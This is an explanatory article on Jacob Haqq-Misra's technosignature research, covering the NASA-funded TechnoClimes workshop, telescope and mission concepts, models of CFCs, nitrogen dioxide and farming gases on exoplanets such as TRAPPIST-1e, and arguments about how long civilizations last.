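# Jacob Haqq-Misra's research on technosignatures and the NASA-funded TechnoClimes workshop

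## Technosignatures and the 2020 TechnoClimes workshop

Jacob Haqq-Misra is an astrobiologist at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science in Seattle. He studies how astronomers could detect technology on planets around other stars, and what finding it, or repeatedly failing to find it, would imply about how long technological civilizations last. In August 2020 he chaired the organizing committee of TechnoClimes, a NASA-funded online workshop that set a research agenda for the field.

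A technosignature is evidence of technology beyond Earth that astronomers could observe from a distance. Radio signals are the familiar example. In an interview with the news site The Debrief, Haqq-Misra added city lights, large deployments of solar panels, industrial gases, free-floating spacecraft and megastructures such as Dyson spheres, which are hypothetical swarms of energy collectors around a star. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007, according to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026). A biosignature is the equivalent evidence for life in general, technological or not. The standard example is an atmosphere that contains both oxygen and methane. The two gases destroy each other, so something has to keep replacing both, and on Earth that is mostly life.

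### Reading a gas in starlight

Much of Haqq-Misra's own work concerns atmospheric technosignatures, which are gases whose abundance would point to technology. Each gas absorbs light at its own set of wavelengths. These appear as dips in a spectrum, which shows the light's brightness at each wavelength. Astronomers can use the dips to identify the gas and estimate its abundance.

One of the two main ways to get such a spectrum from a distant planet is to observe a transit, when the planet passes in front of its star as seen from Earth. Some starlight then passes through the ring of air around the planet's edge. At wavelengths where a gas absorbs light, the ring becomes opaque and the planet blocks slightly more starlight, so it looks a little larger than at neighboring wavelengths. The effect is greatest for small stars, because the ring covers a larger fraction of the star's disc.

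Reflected light usually works better for planets of Sun-like stars. A mask inside the telescope (a coronagraph) or a separate spacecraft in front of it (a starshade) blocks the star's direct light. The telescope then collects starlight that has passed down through the planet's atmosphere and been reflected back out, so the gas can absorb light on both passes.

### The Drake equation and L

How many technosignatures are there to find? Nobody knows, but astronomers usually organize their ignorance with an equation that Frank Drake wrote to structure a 1961 meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia:

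$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

In the Drake equation, N is the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy now, and R is the rate at which stars form. The next five factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per such system, and the fractions of those planets on which life, then intelligence, then detectable technology arise. The last factor, L, is longevity, the average time a technological civilization stays detectable. If the first six factors multiply to one new civilization per century, N is 100 when L is 10,000 years and 2 when L is 200 years.

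Astronomers have decent estimates for the early factors in the Drake equation. Drake put star formation at one star per year, and Vidal and colleagues give a recent range of 2 to 16. There is no comparable measurement of L, the lifetime of a civilization. Vidal and colleagues also argue that L should be the average lifetime of any technosignature, since a technology can outlast its makers or spread to other systems. This definition is more useful to a survey astronomer because satellites can still block starlight after the civilization that built them has died.

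### NASA leaves and comes back

NASA briefly ran two radio projects in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), one at the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico and one with the Deep Space Network antennas in California. It ended both abruptly in 1993, when they had hardly started, according to *Ideas for future NASA missions searching for extraterrestrial civilizations*, an announcement from the Canary Islands astrophysics institute (IAC). The agency then stayed away from the field for about 25 years. In *SETI & Technosignatures*, the astronomer Wright (2019) blamed institutional inertia, which he traced to old political grandstanding, confusion with UFOs, and uncertainty about what "SETI" covered.

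In September 2018 NASA held a three-day workshop at the Lunar and Planetary Institute in Houston. NASA asked participants what searches had already ruled out, which advances were close, what might come later, and how the agency could work with private funders. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (NASA, 2018), published two months later, describes a very small field with no regular federal funding for decades, almost no graduate teaching, and fewer than ten doctoral dissertations on searches. Private money had kept radio work going. The largest program, Breakthrough Listen, began in 2015 with $100 million for ten years.

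NASA's Exobiology program funded the follow-up workshop, TechnoClimes, which the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science hosted from 3 to 7 August 2020. It moved online because of the pandemic and had 53 participants from 13 countries. They settled on four objectives, each later the subject of a paper: to get more astronomers to use existing and planned telescopes to search for technosignatures, to outline missions designed for that search, to prepare for a discovery that first appears as an unexplained anomaly in another field, and to build a larger research community.

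### Telescopes that already exist or soon might

In *Searching for technosignatures in exoplanetary systems with current and future missions*, Haqq-Misra, Schwieterman and colleagues (2022) examined which telescopes could detect technosignatures. They covered ultraviolet, visible and infrared light, and left out radio because radio astronomers already knew the subject. The paper's central table sets 22 missions and types of facility against eight kinds of technosignature. The rows run from finished missions such as the Kepler planet-hunting telescope, through the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), to concepts that may never fly. The columns are laser beacons, atmospheric gases (in two wavelength ranges), solar panels, city lights, urban heat islands, and megastructures seen either in transit or by their waste heat.

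A green cell means that a peer-reviewed study has found the signature detectable with that telescope in *at least one* star system. Yellow means that it might be detectable somewhere but needs more study, and red means that it is not detectable anywhere. One very favorable target is therefore enough for green. For example, one of the studies behind the atmospheric columns considered JWST observing an Earth-like planet that has ten times Earth's level of certain industrial gases and crosses a white dwarf, the small remnant of a dead star. Nobody had found such a planet. Haqq-Misra and colleagues state that they derive no new detection limits, so the table is best read as an index to other people's calculations, with the yellow cells showing which calculations still need to be done.

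The paper shows that many existing telescopes can detect lasers and transiting megastructures, often in archived data, while detecting gases and surface features mostly requires the next generation of instruments. When the paper appeared, no one had carried out a significant search for technosignature gases or surface features. Missions due within five to ten years had already passed the design stage, so only later concepts could still be changed to suit a technosignature search.

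Two large space telescopes, LUVOIR (with a mirror of 15 or 8 meters) and HabEx, were among the most distant concepts. City lights are a good test of what they could have done, because the physics is simple. Artificial light from Earth's night side averages about 0.035 erg per square centimeter per second. City centers are over a thousand times brighter, but cities cover very little of the planet. Thomas Beatty, one of the paper's coauthors, calculated what LUVOIR and HabEx would see in 100 hours, assuming that street lamps are the high-pressure sodium type, whose light falls mostly between 550 and 650 nanometers. No version of either telescope could detect Earth's own level of city cover. The larger LUVOIR could detect about twelve times that level, or 0.6 percent of the surface, on Proxima Centauri b, which orbits the star nearest the Sun.

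Cities on more distant planets would have to be larger to be detected. The limiting case is an ecumenopolis, a planet covered entirely by one city. It would emit about 63 erg per square centimeter per second, some 1,800 times Earth's average, and either telescope could detect such a planet orbiting any of roughly 30 to 50 nearby stars.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose a telescope checks all of those stars and finds no planet-wide city. That is still a measurement. Let f be the fraction of stars that have one. The chance that a single star has none is 1 − f, and the chance that n stars in a row have none is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times. If f were large, an empty search would be a remarkable fluke. To set a limit at confidence C, find the value of f at which the chance of an empty search has dropped to 1 − C:

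$$(1-f)^n = 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad f_{max} = 1-(1-C)^{1/n}$$

At 1 sigma (68 percent confidence), the formula gives a limit of 3.8 percent for 30 stars and 2.3 percent for 50, which matches the range of about 2 to 4 percent that Haqq-Misra and colleagues quote. At 3 sigma (99.7 percent), they quote about 10 to 15 percent, but the formula gives 11 to 18 percent for the same samples, so their 3 sigma limit looks slightly optimistic.

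| Stars searched, nothing found | Limit at 68% (1 sigma) | Limit at 95% | Limit at 99.7% (3 sigma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.5% | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| 30 | 3.8% | 9.5% | 17.9% |
| 50 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.30% | 0.59% |

The last row is roughly the scale of Nautilus, a proposed fleet of 35 space telescopes that would survey 1,000 Earth-like candidates. For large n, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so surveying ten times as many stars makes the limit one-tenth as large.

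The formula assumes that the telescope would certainly have detected the signature at every star on the list. If it would have done so only half the time, the limit roughly doubles. The limit is also per star, and many stars have no suitable planet. An analysis of Kepler's catalog that Haqq-Misra and colleagues cite found that about half of Sun-like stars should have a rocky planet in the habitable zone, where liquid water could exist on the surface. If that holds for the 30 to 50 stars here, the 1-sigma limit per such planet is about 4.5 to 7 percent.

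More important, the limit applies only to what the telescope could have detected. Finding no ecumenopolis around fifty stars would not rule out a copy of present-day Earth around each of them. An empty search also can't distinguish between civilizations rarely building an ecumenopolis and building one that doesn't last, since in both cases few stars have one at any given moment. Even so, a firm limit on some kinds of technology would be more than anyone has now, and it would be relevant to arguments about the Great Filter, the hardest step between lifeless matter and a long-lived civilization.

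### Missions built for the purpose

In the second paper, *Concepts for future missions to search for technosignatures*, Socas-Navarro, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2021) set budgets aside and asked what a dedicated search could do with current or near-term technology. They needed a common scale to compare ideas as different as a Moon orbiter and a galaxy survey. They did not want to rank civilizations as more or less "advanced", because a very sophisticated civilization might be harder to detect than a young one that fills its air with pollutants.

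Their answer is the ichnoscale, written ι and named from the Greek for footprint. It is the size of a technosignature divided by the size of its equivalent made with current Earth technology. For an orbiting structure, that equivalent is the International Space Station. An interstellar probe scores only slightly above 1, since engineers are already designing one. Socas-Navarro had earlier found that the ring of satellites in geostationary orbit grew exponentially over about 20 years. If that growth continued, doubling roughly every seven and a half years, Earth's ring would reach ι = 10^8 in about 200 years. The paper treats building that many satellites as a question of motivation more than feasibility.

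They then plot ι against the number of places to search, which is one for artifacts on the Moon and about a billion for Dyson spheres. The best search would combine a low ι, many targets and a signal that stays on, so that other astronomers could confirm it. None of their proposals has all three. Laser pulses come closest, but a pulse may never repeat. The preference for low ι rests on the assumption that modest civilizations outnumber conspicuous ones, which is a reasonable guess with no data behind it. The value of ι also depends on what one measures. For example, a structure ten times as wide as the space station has an ι of 10 by width and about 100 by the area it blocks in transit.

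Several of the mission concepts would search within the solar system. A star passes within about a light-year of the Sun every 100,000 years or so, so there have been tens of thousands of occasions since life began when another civilization might have sent a probe. The Moon's surface changes so slowly that wreckage could survive there for millions of years or longer. Socas-Navarro and colleagues propose an orbiter with a 40-centimeter telescope that would map the whole Moon at 10 centimeters per pixel. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter reaches 50 centimeters per pixel, and only at selected sites. A full map would contain nearly four quadrillion pixels, far too many to send to Earth, so onboard software would rate how unusual each image is and transmit only the most unusual ones, along with some context.

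Another idea is to keep a spacecraft ready to launch toward the next object that arrives from outside the solar system. Astronomers spotted 'Oumuamua, the first known object of this kind, when it was already on its way out, and their data were too poor to settle what it was. With enough warning, a conventional rocket might catch such an object within 20 years. A third concept is a space telescope of about 3 meters that would survey the whole sky in infrared light, out to wavelengths of at least 100 microns, for the waste heat of Dyson spheres up to a few thousand light-years away.

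All three would be worthwhile for their ordinary science (lunar geology, interstellar objects, dust and faint stars) even if they found no technology, and this is deliberate. The Houston report had already quoted Freeman Dyson's rule that any search for aliens should give interesting results even if it finds none.

### Anomalies, and the people to notice them

Lists like these only cover technology that someone has thought of. The third paper starts from the possibility that the first technosignature will be something nobody predicted, found by an astronomer studying something else. In *Evaluation of investigational paradigms for the discovery of non-canonical astrophysical phenomena*, Singam, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2020) compare designing observations to test a specific hypothesis with collecting data broadly and looking for whatever doesn't fit. They recommend starting with the broad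 search, then using focused tests to investigate the oddities it turns up.

Haqq-Misra wrote the philosophical part. He links hypothesis testing to Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by rejecting ideas that fail tests. He links the search for anomalies to Thomas Kuhn, who argued that anomalies accumulate until a field has to replace its basic picture. He treats the two accounts as complementary, and the recommended sequence depends on this.

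Singam illustrates the point with made-up data, the sum of two familiar processes, one unknown process and random noise. A researcher who tests only the familiar processes gets a statistically good fit, stops there and misses the unknown one. Another who notices an odd spike, watches for it to recur and subtracts the known processes is left with a rough outline of the unknown one. The example favors the second approach because the unknown process happens to produce a spike. The paper concedes that a broad search may overlook subtle anomalies.

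False alarms look like the bigger problem. The paper flags a reading as a possible anomaly at 3 standard deviations from the expected value and accepts it as genuine at 5. It bases these thresholds on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and says that at most 1/k² of readings lie more than k standard deviations from the expected value. For k = 5, the limit is 4 percent, so in a survey of a million readings, up to 40,000 could pass the higher threshold by chance. Real noise usually produces far fewer extreme readings than that, but a survey team would have to show this for its own instrument before trusting the threshold.

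In response to the last objective, which was about people, Sofia Sheikh and colleagues asked the planetary science decadal survey to include technosignature searches, alongside biosignatures, in its funding recommendations (*Technosignatures as a Priority in Planetary Science*, 2021). In this report, written every ten years, US researchers advise NASA on priorities. The workshop had also called for wider international participation and more support for early-career researchers. *SETI in 2020* (2021) records two other NASA grants to technosignature researchers in the year of the workshop, and notes that Congress kept signaling that the subject belonged at NASA but did not set aside funds for it.

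### After the workshop

The astronomers' decadal survey, Astro2020, recommended a single telescope between LUVOIR and HabEx rather than either one as designed. It would have a mirror of about 6 meters and take spectra of around 25 potentially habitable planets. In a white paper, *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Astro2020 Report*, Haqq-Misra, Sheikh and colleagues (2022) described what each recommended project could do for technosignatures. They asked only that each project list technosignatures among its stated scientific aims, probably at no extra cost, without letting them drive its design. A companion report, *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022), did the same for missions within the solar system.

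NASA has since named the 6-meter telescope the Habitable Worlds Observatory. Its technology is still being developed, and it seems unlikely to launch before about 2040. A 6-meter mirror collects about a sixth of the light of LUVOIR's 15-meter version, so Haqq-Misra and colleagues expect it to need longer observations for the same result. If the telescope searched 25 planets for a signature it could reliably detect and found none, the result would show, at 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 11 percent of such planets have that signature.

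Haqq-Misra also continued to build the research community. In 2024 he proposed an online symposium on technosignatures, to be held from 2 to 6 March 2026, to the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world body of professional astronomers. The IAU's *Letters of Intent received in 2024* lists him as the contact and as chair of the scientific organizing committee. Blue Marble Space was still posting talks from the symposium in November 2026. In one of them, Nick Siegler, a coauthor of the Astro2020 white paper, presents NASA's own database of technosignatures.

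## Computer models of industrial and farming gases

The workshop's mission table relied on calculations of what a telescope would detect if a planet's air contained a given gas. Haqq-Misra led or coauthored several studies of this kind, covering nitrogen dioxide (NO2) from burning fuel, ammonia and nitrous oxide from fertilized fields, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry has used as refrigerants and cleaning agents.

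### From a gas to a signal-to-noise ratio

The researchers first set the amount of the gas, or the rate at which the planet's surface emits it, and work out the atmosphere that would result. They feed this atmosphere into the Planetary Spectrum Generator, a public program that produces the spectrum a given telescope would record. They run the program twice, with the gas and without it. The difference between the two spectra is the gas's own contribution, and dividing it by the expected measurement noise gives the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A gas usually absorbs at many wavelengths, and the SNRs at the separate wavelengths combine like this:

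$$\text{SNR} = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{\text{with}_i - \text{without}_i}{\text{noise}_i}\right)^2}$$

An SNR of 1 means that the signal is no larger than a typical error. The studies treat about 5 as a detection.

Much of the noise comes from the random arrival of photons. It averages out as the telescope collects more light, so SNR grows with the square root of observing time, and doubling it takes four times as long. Other errors recur in every observation and never average out. They form the noise floor. If the random noise after one hour is σ₁ and the floor is σ_f, a signal of size S has roughly this SNR after t hours:

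$$\text{SNR}(t) = \frac{S}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/t + \sigma_f^2}}$$

At first, random noise dominates and the square-root rule holds, but later the SNR levels off at S/σ_f. For transits, astronomers measure S in parts per million (ppm) of the star's light. At a single wavelength, a 40 ppm signal could approach an SNR of 4 with a 10 ppm floor, but could never reach 1 with a 50 ppm floor.

### CFCs on TRAPPIST-1e

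TRAPPIST-1 is a star barely larger than Jupiter, about 40 light-years away, with seven Earth-sized planets. Planet e orbits in the habitable zone, and the star's small size makes the planet a good target for transit observations. In *Detectability of Chlorofluorocarbons in the Atmospheres of Habitable M-dwarf Planets* (2022), Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues simulated planet e with a three-dimensional climate model. They assumed a global ocean, one side permanently facing the star, and an atmosphere of nitrogen with some water vapor and carbon dioxide.

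They then added two gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, at 0, 1, 2 and 5 times Earth's level. Even the 5x case has fewer than four CFC molecules per billion molecules of air. These small amounts matter because CFCs absorb strongly in infrared light between 8 and 14 microns. The higher levels are fairly realistic because, by the study's projection, Earth could have passed 2x if governments had not limited CFC production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

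With a 10 ppm noise floor, about 100 hours of JWST observations during transits would give a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 at 1x, 5 at 2x and 10 at 5x. With a 50 ppm floor, even the 5x case would be undetectable however long the telescope observed. Haqq-Misra and colleagues call the 10 ppm floor optimistic and the 50 ppm floor very conservative. The result depends mostly on the noise floor, which nobody had yet measured because JWST had not begun its scientific work.

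Collecting a hundred hours of transit data would also take years. Planet e transits once every six days, for about an hour, so JWST would have to observe almost every available transit from mid-2022 to mid-2028. Observing before and after each transit would double or triple the total hours. The study's estimate of about 300 hours is still half an earlier estimate of 600 hours for detecting ozone on a planet with air like modern Earth's, so present-day industry might be easier to detect on planet e than present-day life.

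How easily a telescope could detect these gases depends heavily on the star. For a planet of a larger red dwarf only 16 light-years away, a proposed infrared telescope called Origins would need about 600 hours to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 at 2x. JWST could not detect Earth's CFCs from the distance of TRAPPIST-1, because the Sun is so much bigger than TRAPPIST-1.

The simulation also kept CFC levels fixed and included no chemistry to create or destroy the gases. On Earth, ultraviolet light breaks them up in the upper atmosphere. Red dwarfs generally give their planets less of this light, so the gases might last longer there, but nobody had modeled this.

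Identifying the gas is a separate problem, because methane, ammonia, carbon monoxide and other gases absorb at some of the same wavelengths. The study did not test whether an astronomer could recover CFCs from a real spectrum. Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues note in *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (2024) that another team has since recovered the abundances of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from a transit spectrum of Earth, reconstructed from satellite data. That spectrum is much cleaner than any JWST could get of TRAPPIST-1e. A confirmed identification would be strong evidence of technology, since neither CFC has a known natural source on Earth.

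### JWST observations of TRAPPIST-1e

JWST observed four transits of planet e between June and October 2023. Espinoza, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, could not tell from these transits whether the planet has an atmosphere. The data fit a featureless spectrum, which a bare rock or high clouds would produce, about as well as one shaped by atmospheric gases. They ruled out an atmosphere of more than about 80 percent hydrogen, but an Earth-like one remains possible. The CFC study assumes that the planet has an atmosphere, which observations have not yet confirmed.

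The main obstacle is the star. A transit spectrum compares the strip of the star behind the planet with the star as a whole, and hot or cold spots elsewhere on the disc distort the comparison differently at each wavelength. Planet e seemed to block 0.56 percent of the starlight in one transit and 0.49 percent in another six days later, a difference of 774 ppm, presumably because the star had changed.

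Existing models of starspots could not reproduce these distortions. Espinoza and colleagues instead fitted a flexible statistical curve to each visit, attributing features that changed between visits to the star and those that stayed the same to the planet. This left errors of about 50 ppm. Any starspot signal that persisted through all four visits would still count as part of the planet's spectrum.

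That 50 ppm is the error after four transits, so it doesn't confirm the pessimistic noise floor, and it may shrink with more transits. If it followed the square-root rule, 100 transits would bring it down to 10 ppm, the same as the optimistic floor. But these spectra stop at 5 microns, and the CFC features start at 8, where JWST uses a different instrument. The star may distort the spectrum less there. In simulations of the neighboring planet f, *Veiled in Starlight* (2026) found that the star badly obscured features at wavelengths below 1.5 microns. However, Espinoza and colleagues found strong distortion between 3 and 5 microns, where some predictions were lower.

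Astronomers are now trying to use planet b, which has no thick atmosphere, to correct for the star's effect on planet e's spectrum. *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025) describes 15 occasions on which b and e transit within eight hours of each other, before the star has rotated far. Dividing one planet's spectrum by the other's should remove most of the star's imprint. If this works as planned, the 15 pairs of transits should show whether e has an Earth-like atmosphere. An earlier trial on planets b and c cut the stellar noise by a factor of 2.5 at wavelengths below 2 microns, according to *Leveraging Impact Parameter to Mitigate the Transit Light Source Effect* (2026), which described the e/b program as still ongoing in August 2026.

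*Detecting atmospheres in the presence of stellar contamination* (2026) uses planet b differently, to measure how often the star alone produces a signal that looks like an atmosphere. Any future claim to have detected CFCs would need a similar control. The star may not distort every observation, though. *Atmospheric Reconnaissance of TRAPPIST-1 f with JWST NIRISS SOSS* (2026) reports no evidence of such distortion for planet f.

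### Nitrogen dioxide

Nitrogen dioxide absorbs visible and ultraviolet light, so astronomers could look for it in the light reflected by planets of Sun-like stars. Human activity emits nitrogen oxides containing about 32 million tonnes of nitrogen a year, mostly from engines and power plants. Soil bacteria and lightning emit about 10.6 million tonnes. *Nitrogen Dioxide Pollution as a Signature of Extraterrestrial Technology* (Kopparapu, Arney and colleagues, 2021), which Haqq-Misra coauthored, puts the human emissions into a one-dimensional model with 72 chemical species and 309 reactions.

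Light with wavelengths between 290 and 420 nanometers splits NO2 into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom. The Sun emits far more of this light than cooler stars do. In the model, sunlight splits NO2 about 60 times as fast as light from a star like Proxima Centauri does. With the same emissions, a planet orbiting the cooler star has only about five times as much NO2, because most of the nitric oxide soon takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes NO2 again.

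Kopparapu and colleagues calculated that a 15-meter space telescope would need about 400 hours to detect Earth's present NO2 with an SNR of 5, on a cloudless planet orbiting a Sun-like star 10 parsecs (33 light-years) away. The square-root rule shows why a short observation is hopeless:

$$5 \times \sqrt{10/400} \approx 0.8$$

After 10 hours the signal is still smaller than the noise, and even ten times Earth's emissions would not give a useful signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in that time. Observing for four times as long doubles the SNR. Hubble has spent about 400 hours on a single project, but that project imaged thousands of galaxies, while this search would study one planet.

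Clouds absorb in the same range and hide part of the NO2 feature. When the researchers added cloud layers by hand, the time needed to detect it rose slightly. A more serious problem is that NO2 produces one broad dip instead of a distinctive set of narrow ones, and airborne particles about half a micron across can produce a dip of exactly the same shape. Even a secure detection of NO2 would not show where it came from. Astronomers would have to estimate the emission rate and then show that bacteria and lightning could not supply it.

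The paper's abstract states that global NO2 levels were once three times higher, which would make the Earth of 40 years ago an easier target. The body gives that figure only for the United States, from 1980 to 2019, which is correct because the data come from *Nitrogen Dioxide Trends*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page that covers American monitors. The EPA's *Air Quality* summary reports that annual concentrations had fallen 68 percent by 2025, still about a threefold drop.

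### How far away could Earth be detected?

In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) asked how far away humanity could detect a copy of itself using only instruments that exist or are in development. The atmospheric signature they include is NO2, observed for 300 hours with a 6-meter telescope like the planned Habitable Worlds Observatory. They leave out CFCs because these are easier to detect around small stars than around a star like the Sun.

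| Signature of Earth | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, aimed and intermittent | 12,000 |
| Radio transmissions to spacecraft | 65 |
| Communication lasers | 5.9 |
| NO2 | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

Radio is detectable from much farther away, but only when someone points a powerful transmitter in the right direction. Among the things Earth emits without aiming them at the sky, NO2 is detectable from the greatest distance, but its range of 5.7 light-years includes only one other star system, Alpha Centauri. The estimate assumes no clouds and uses the 1980 peak level, which Sheikh and colleagues call global although it is again the American figure.

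The distance given by Sheikh and colleagues looks low, however. A 6-meter telescope collects as much light from a planet 4 parsecs (13 light-years) away as a 15-meter telescope does from one at 10 parsecs. It should therefore reach an SNR of 5 at 4 parsecs in about 400 hours, even at today's NO2 level, based on the result of Kopparapu and colleagues. Sheikh and colleagues scaled their distance from that same result, so it is unclear why theirs is less than half of 4 parsecs. Only a handful of stars are within either distance.

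### Farming as a longer-lasting signature

A civilization that lasts may well stop emitting CFCs and NO2, and astronomers are less likely to detect a brief signature. On Earth, governments restricted CFCs within decades of their widespread use, NO2 pollution in the United States is falling, and fossil fuels will run out. The CFC study partly answers this objection by suggesting that another species might be unable to stop, might not care, or might want the warming. This is possible, but the argument then depends on finding a particular kind of civilization.

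In *Disruption of a Planetary Nitrogen Cycle as Evidence of Extraterrestrial Agriculture* (2022), Haqq-Misra, Fauchez and colleagues looked for a technology that a civilization would have reason to keep using. Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it in the form found in air. Since the twentieth century, industry has used the Haber-Bosch process to combine nitrogen with hydrogen and make ammonia for fertilizer. Some ammonia escapes from fields and livestock, and soil microbes turn part of the surplus fertilizer into nitrous oxide. Making the fertilizer requires nitrogen, hydrogen and energy, and with a renewable energy source it could continue for a very long time.

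The study compares four scenarios, with abundances in parts per billion:

| Scenario | Ammonia | Nitrous oxide | Methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth before agriculture | 2 | 170 | 570 |
| Present-day Earth | 10 | 335 | 1,900 |
| 30 billion people | 30 | 590 | 4,300 |
| 100 billion people | 100 | 1,900 | 14,000 |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues modeled future populations of 30 billion and 100 billion people, roughly what all current farmland and all potential farmland could feed. They report the change in transmittance, the share of light that passes through the air, relative to Earth before agriculture. For nitrous oxide, the peak change is about 50 percent with 30 billion people and 70 percent with 100 billion. For ammonia, it is about 25 and 50 percent. Present-day farming produces a weak signal that would be hard to tell from no farming at all.

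The study does not divide these percentages by a telescope's noise, so they are not SNRs, and it gives no observing times. It does describe the 100-billion case as strong enough for several proposed infrared telescopes. The abundances are also rough. The study assumes that each person's contribution stays constant, but applying that rule to the table's first two rows gives about 800 parts per billion of nitrous oxide for 30 billion people, not 590.

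Ammonia is the more doubtful of the two gases. It survives in air for only hours or days, and the figure of 10 for present-day Earth is typical of intensively farmed regions, not the whole planet. Modeling it as evenly spread through the atmosphere therefore probably overstates the signal. The study recommends building a model that includes chemistry and rainfall, which would settle this.

Ammonia does not last long in an atmosphere, so a detectable amount means that something is releasing it continuously. Neither ammonia nor nitrous oxide is enough alone, because microbes produce nitrous oxide naturally and ammonia can form without life where nitrogen meets hydrogen. However, a hydrogen-rich atmosphere could not also hold the oxygen that comes with photosynthesis. The proposed signature is therefore ammonia and nitrous oxide together, on a planet that also shows oxygen, water vapor and carbon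 dioxide. Some false positives might remain, since large populations of wild animals might produce both gases and flares from an active star could create nitrogen compounds. Farming with manure alone could also produce the signature, but that would still be technology.

### Greenhouse gases released on purpose

Schwieterman and colleagues, including Haqq-Misra, avoid the objection in a different way in a study that grew partly out of TechnoClimes. A civilization might deliberately warm its planet to prevent an ice age, or warm a colder neighbor to make it habitable. Suitable gases include sulfur hexafluoride and several compounds of carbon and fluorine, which are far stronger greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide, barely toxic, and harmless to ozone. They can remain in the air for thousands of years. A gas that warms a temperate planet efficiently must absorb between about 8 and 12 microns,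 where much of the planet's heat escapes to space, and this absorption also makes the gas detectable.

The researchers modeled TRAPPIST-1 f, a colder neighbor of planet e, with an Earth-like atmosphere containing three of these gases. To reach an SNR of 5, JWST would need 25 transits with 1 ppm of each gas, 10 transits with 10 ppm and 5 transits with 100 ppm. Ozone at Earth's level would take more than 100. The gases need far fewer transits than CFCs do, largely because the modeled planet has much more of them. Earth's own levels are a few parts per trillion for most of these compounds, roughly a million times lower than in the models. Nobody could detect those levels from another star, so the signature depends entirely on someone choosing to warm a planet with these gases.

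The calculation assumes no noise floor and a perfectly uniform star, so the transit counts look like lower limits given the observations of planet e. LIFE, a proposed group of infrared space telescopes, would not depend on transits because it would observe a planet's own heat. In the simulations, it could detect the three-gas mixture at every level tested within 10 to 50 days, on planets up to 33 light-years away.

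Few natural processes produce these gases. Weathering rocks release a little sulfur hexafluoride and carbon tetrafluoride, and no known organism makes fully fluorinated gases. But a mixture that blocks the whole range from 8 to 12 microns would blur the gases' separate features together, and astronomers might at first see only that the planet absorbs far more infrared light than expected. Schwieterman and colleagues accept that some unknown natural process could cause the same absorption. Astronomers would then have to look for the separate features at shorter wavelengths, where laboratory measurements of how the gases absorb light are still poor or missing.

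## Arguments about how long technological civilizations last

Astronomers can detect a technology only if it is still running, or has left something behind, when they look. Haqq-Misra and others have tried to work out how long civilizations last, but the only evidence they have is humanity's own history and the fact that nobody has yet found another civilization.

### The sustainability solution

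The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if technological civilizations are common, there is no sign of them. Michael Hart gave an influential version in 1975:

1. A civilization that could travel between stars would settle nearby ones, its colonies would settle others, and the number of colonies would grow exponentially.
2. Growth like this would fill the galaxy within roughly 1 to 100 million years, and the galaxy's disk is about 10 billion years old.
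3. Nobody has settled the solar system.
4. Therefore, the galaxy contains no other such civilization.

Hart based the first premise on how humans spread across Earth. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that human history doesn't support the premise. Populations that grow exponentially often use up their resources and then grow more slowly or collapse. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown exponentially. If the same holds elsewhere, an unsettled galaxy shows only that no civilization has kept up exponential growth. There could still be many slow-growing civilizations, or remnants of fast-growing ones that collapsed.

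Haqq-Misra and Baum caution that even the absence of fast-growing civilizations is unproven, because a probe a few meters across could be sitting unnoticed in the asteroid belt. They also argue that the failure to detect extraterrestrial civilizations makes it somewhat more likely, but does not prove, that humanity must stop growing exponentially to survive, since unsustainable growth might be the reason none have been detected.

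The argument works as a reply to Hart because it shows that his conclusion needs an extra assumption. It is much weaker as a theory of what usually happens to civilizations, because all the evidence comes from one species and none of the slow-growing societies it cites could have left the planet.

### How long can energy use keep growing?

In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) looked for a physical limit to growth by updating the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner's 1975 calculations. Some of his forecasts have proved inaccurate, including one of runaway population growth by 2026. Growth has slowed since the 1970s.

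Energy is a firmer limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whatever its source. This heat is now only about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, far too little to matter beside greenhouse gases. But if power use grows by a fixed fraction γ each year from a starting level P₀, it reaches a level P after this many years:

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{P}{P_0}$$

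Mullan and Haqq-Misra take 12°C of warming as roughly the most that humans could physically endure across the planet. Waste heat alone would cause this much warming if humanity used about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, about 1,200 times the power it used in 2015. Power use would reach that level around 2370 if it grew 2 percent a year, as it did from 1975 to 2015, or around 2290 if it grew 2.6 percent a year, the average since 1850.

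Solar power postpones the problem only slightly. Panels warm the planet by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. At 2.6 percent growth, perfectly black panels would cover 40 percent of the planet by about 2330 and cause the same warming. Panels as reflective as the surface beneath them would add no heat, but they would cover the entire planet by about 2350.

Leaving Earth would not solve the problem for long either. At 2.6 percent growth, humanity would need the energy output of a whole galaxy by about 4030, and light takes far longer than 2,000 years to cross the galaxy. No civilization, human or otherwise, can therefore sustain exponential growth at anything like the present rate indefinitely.

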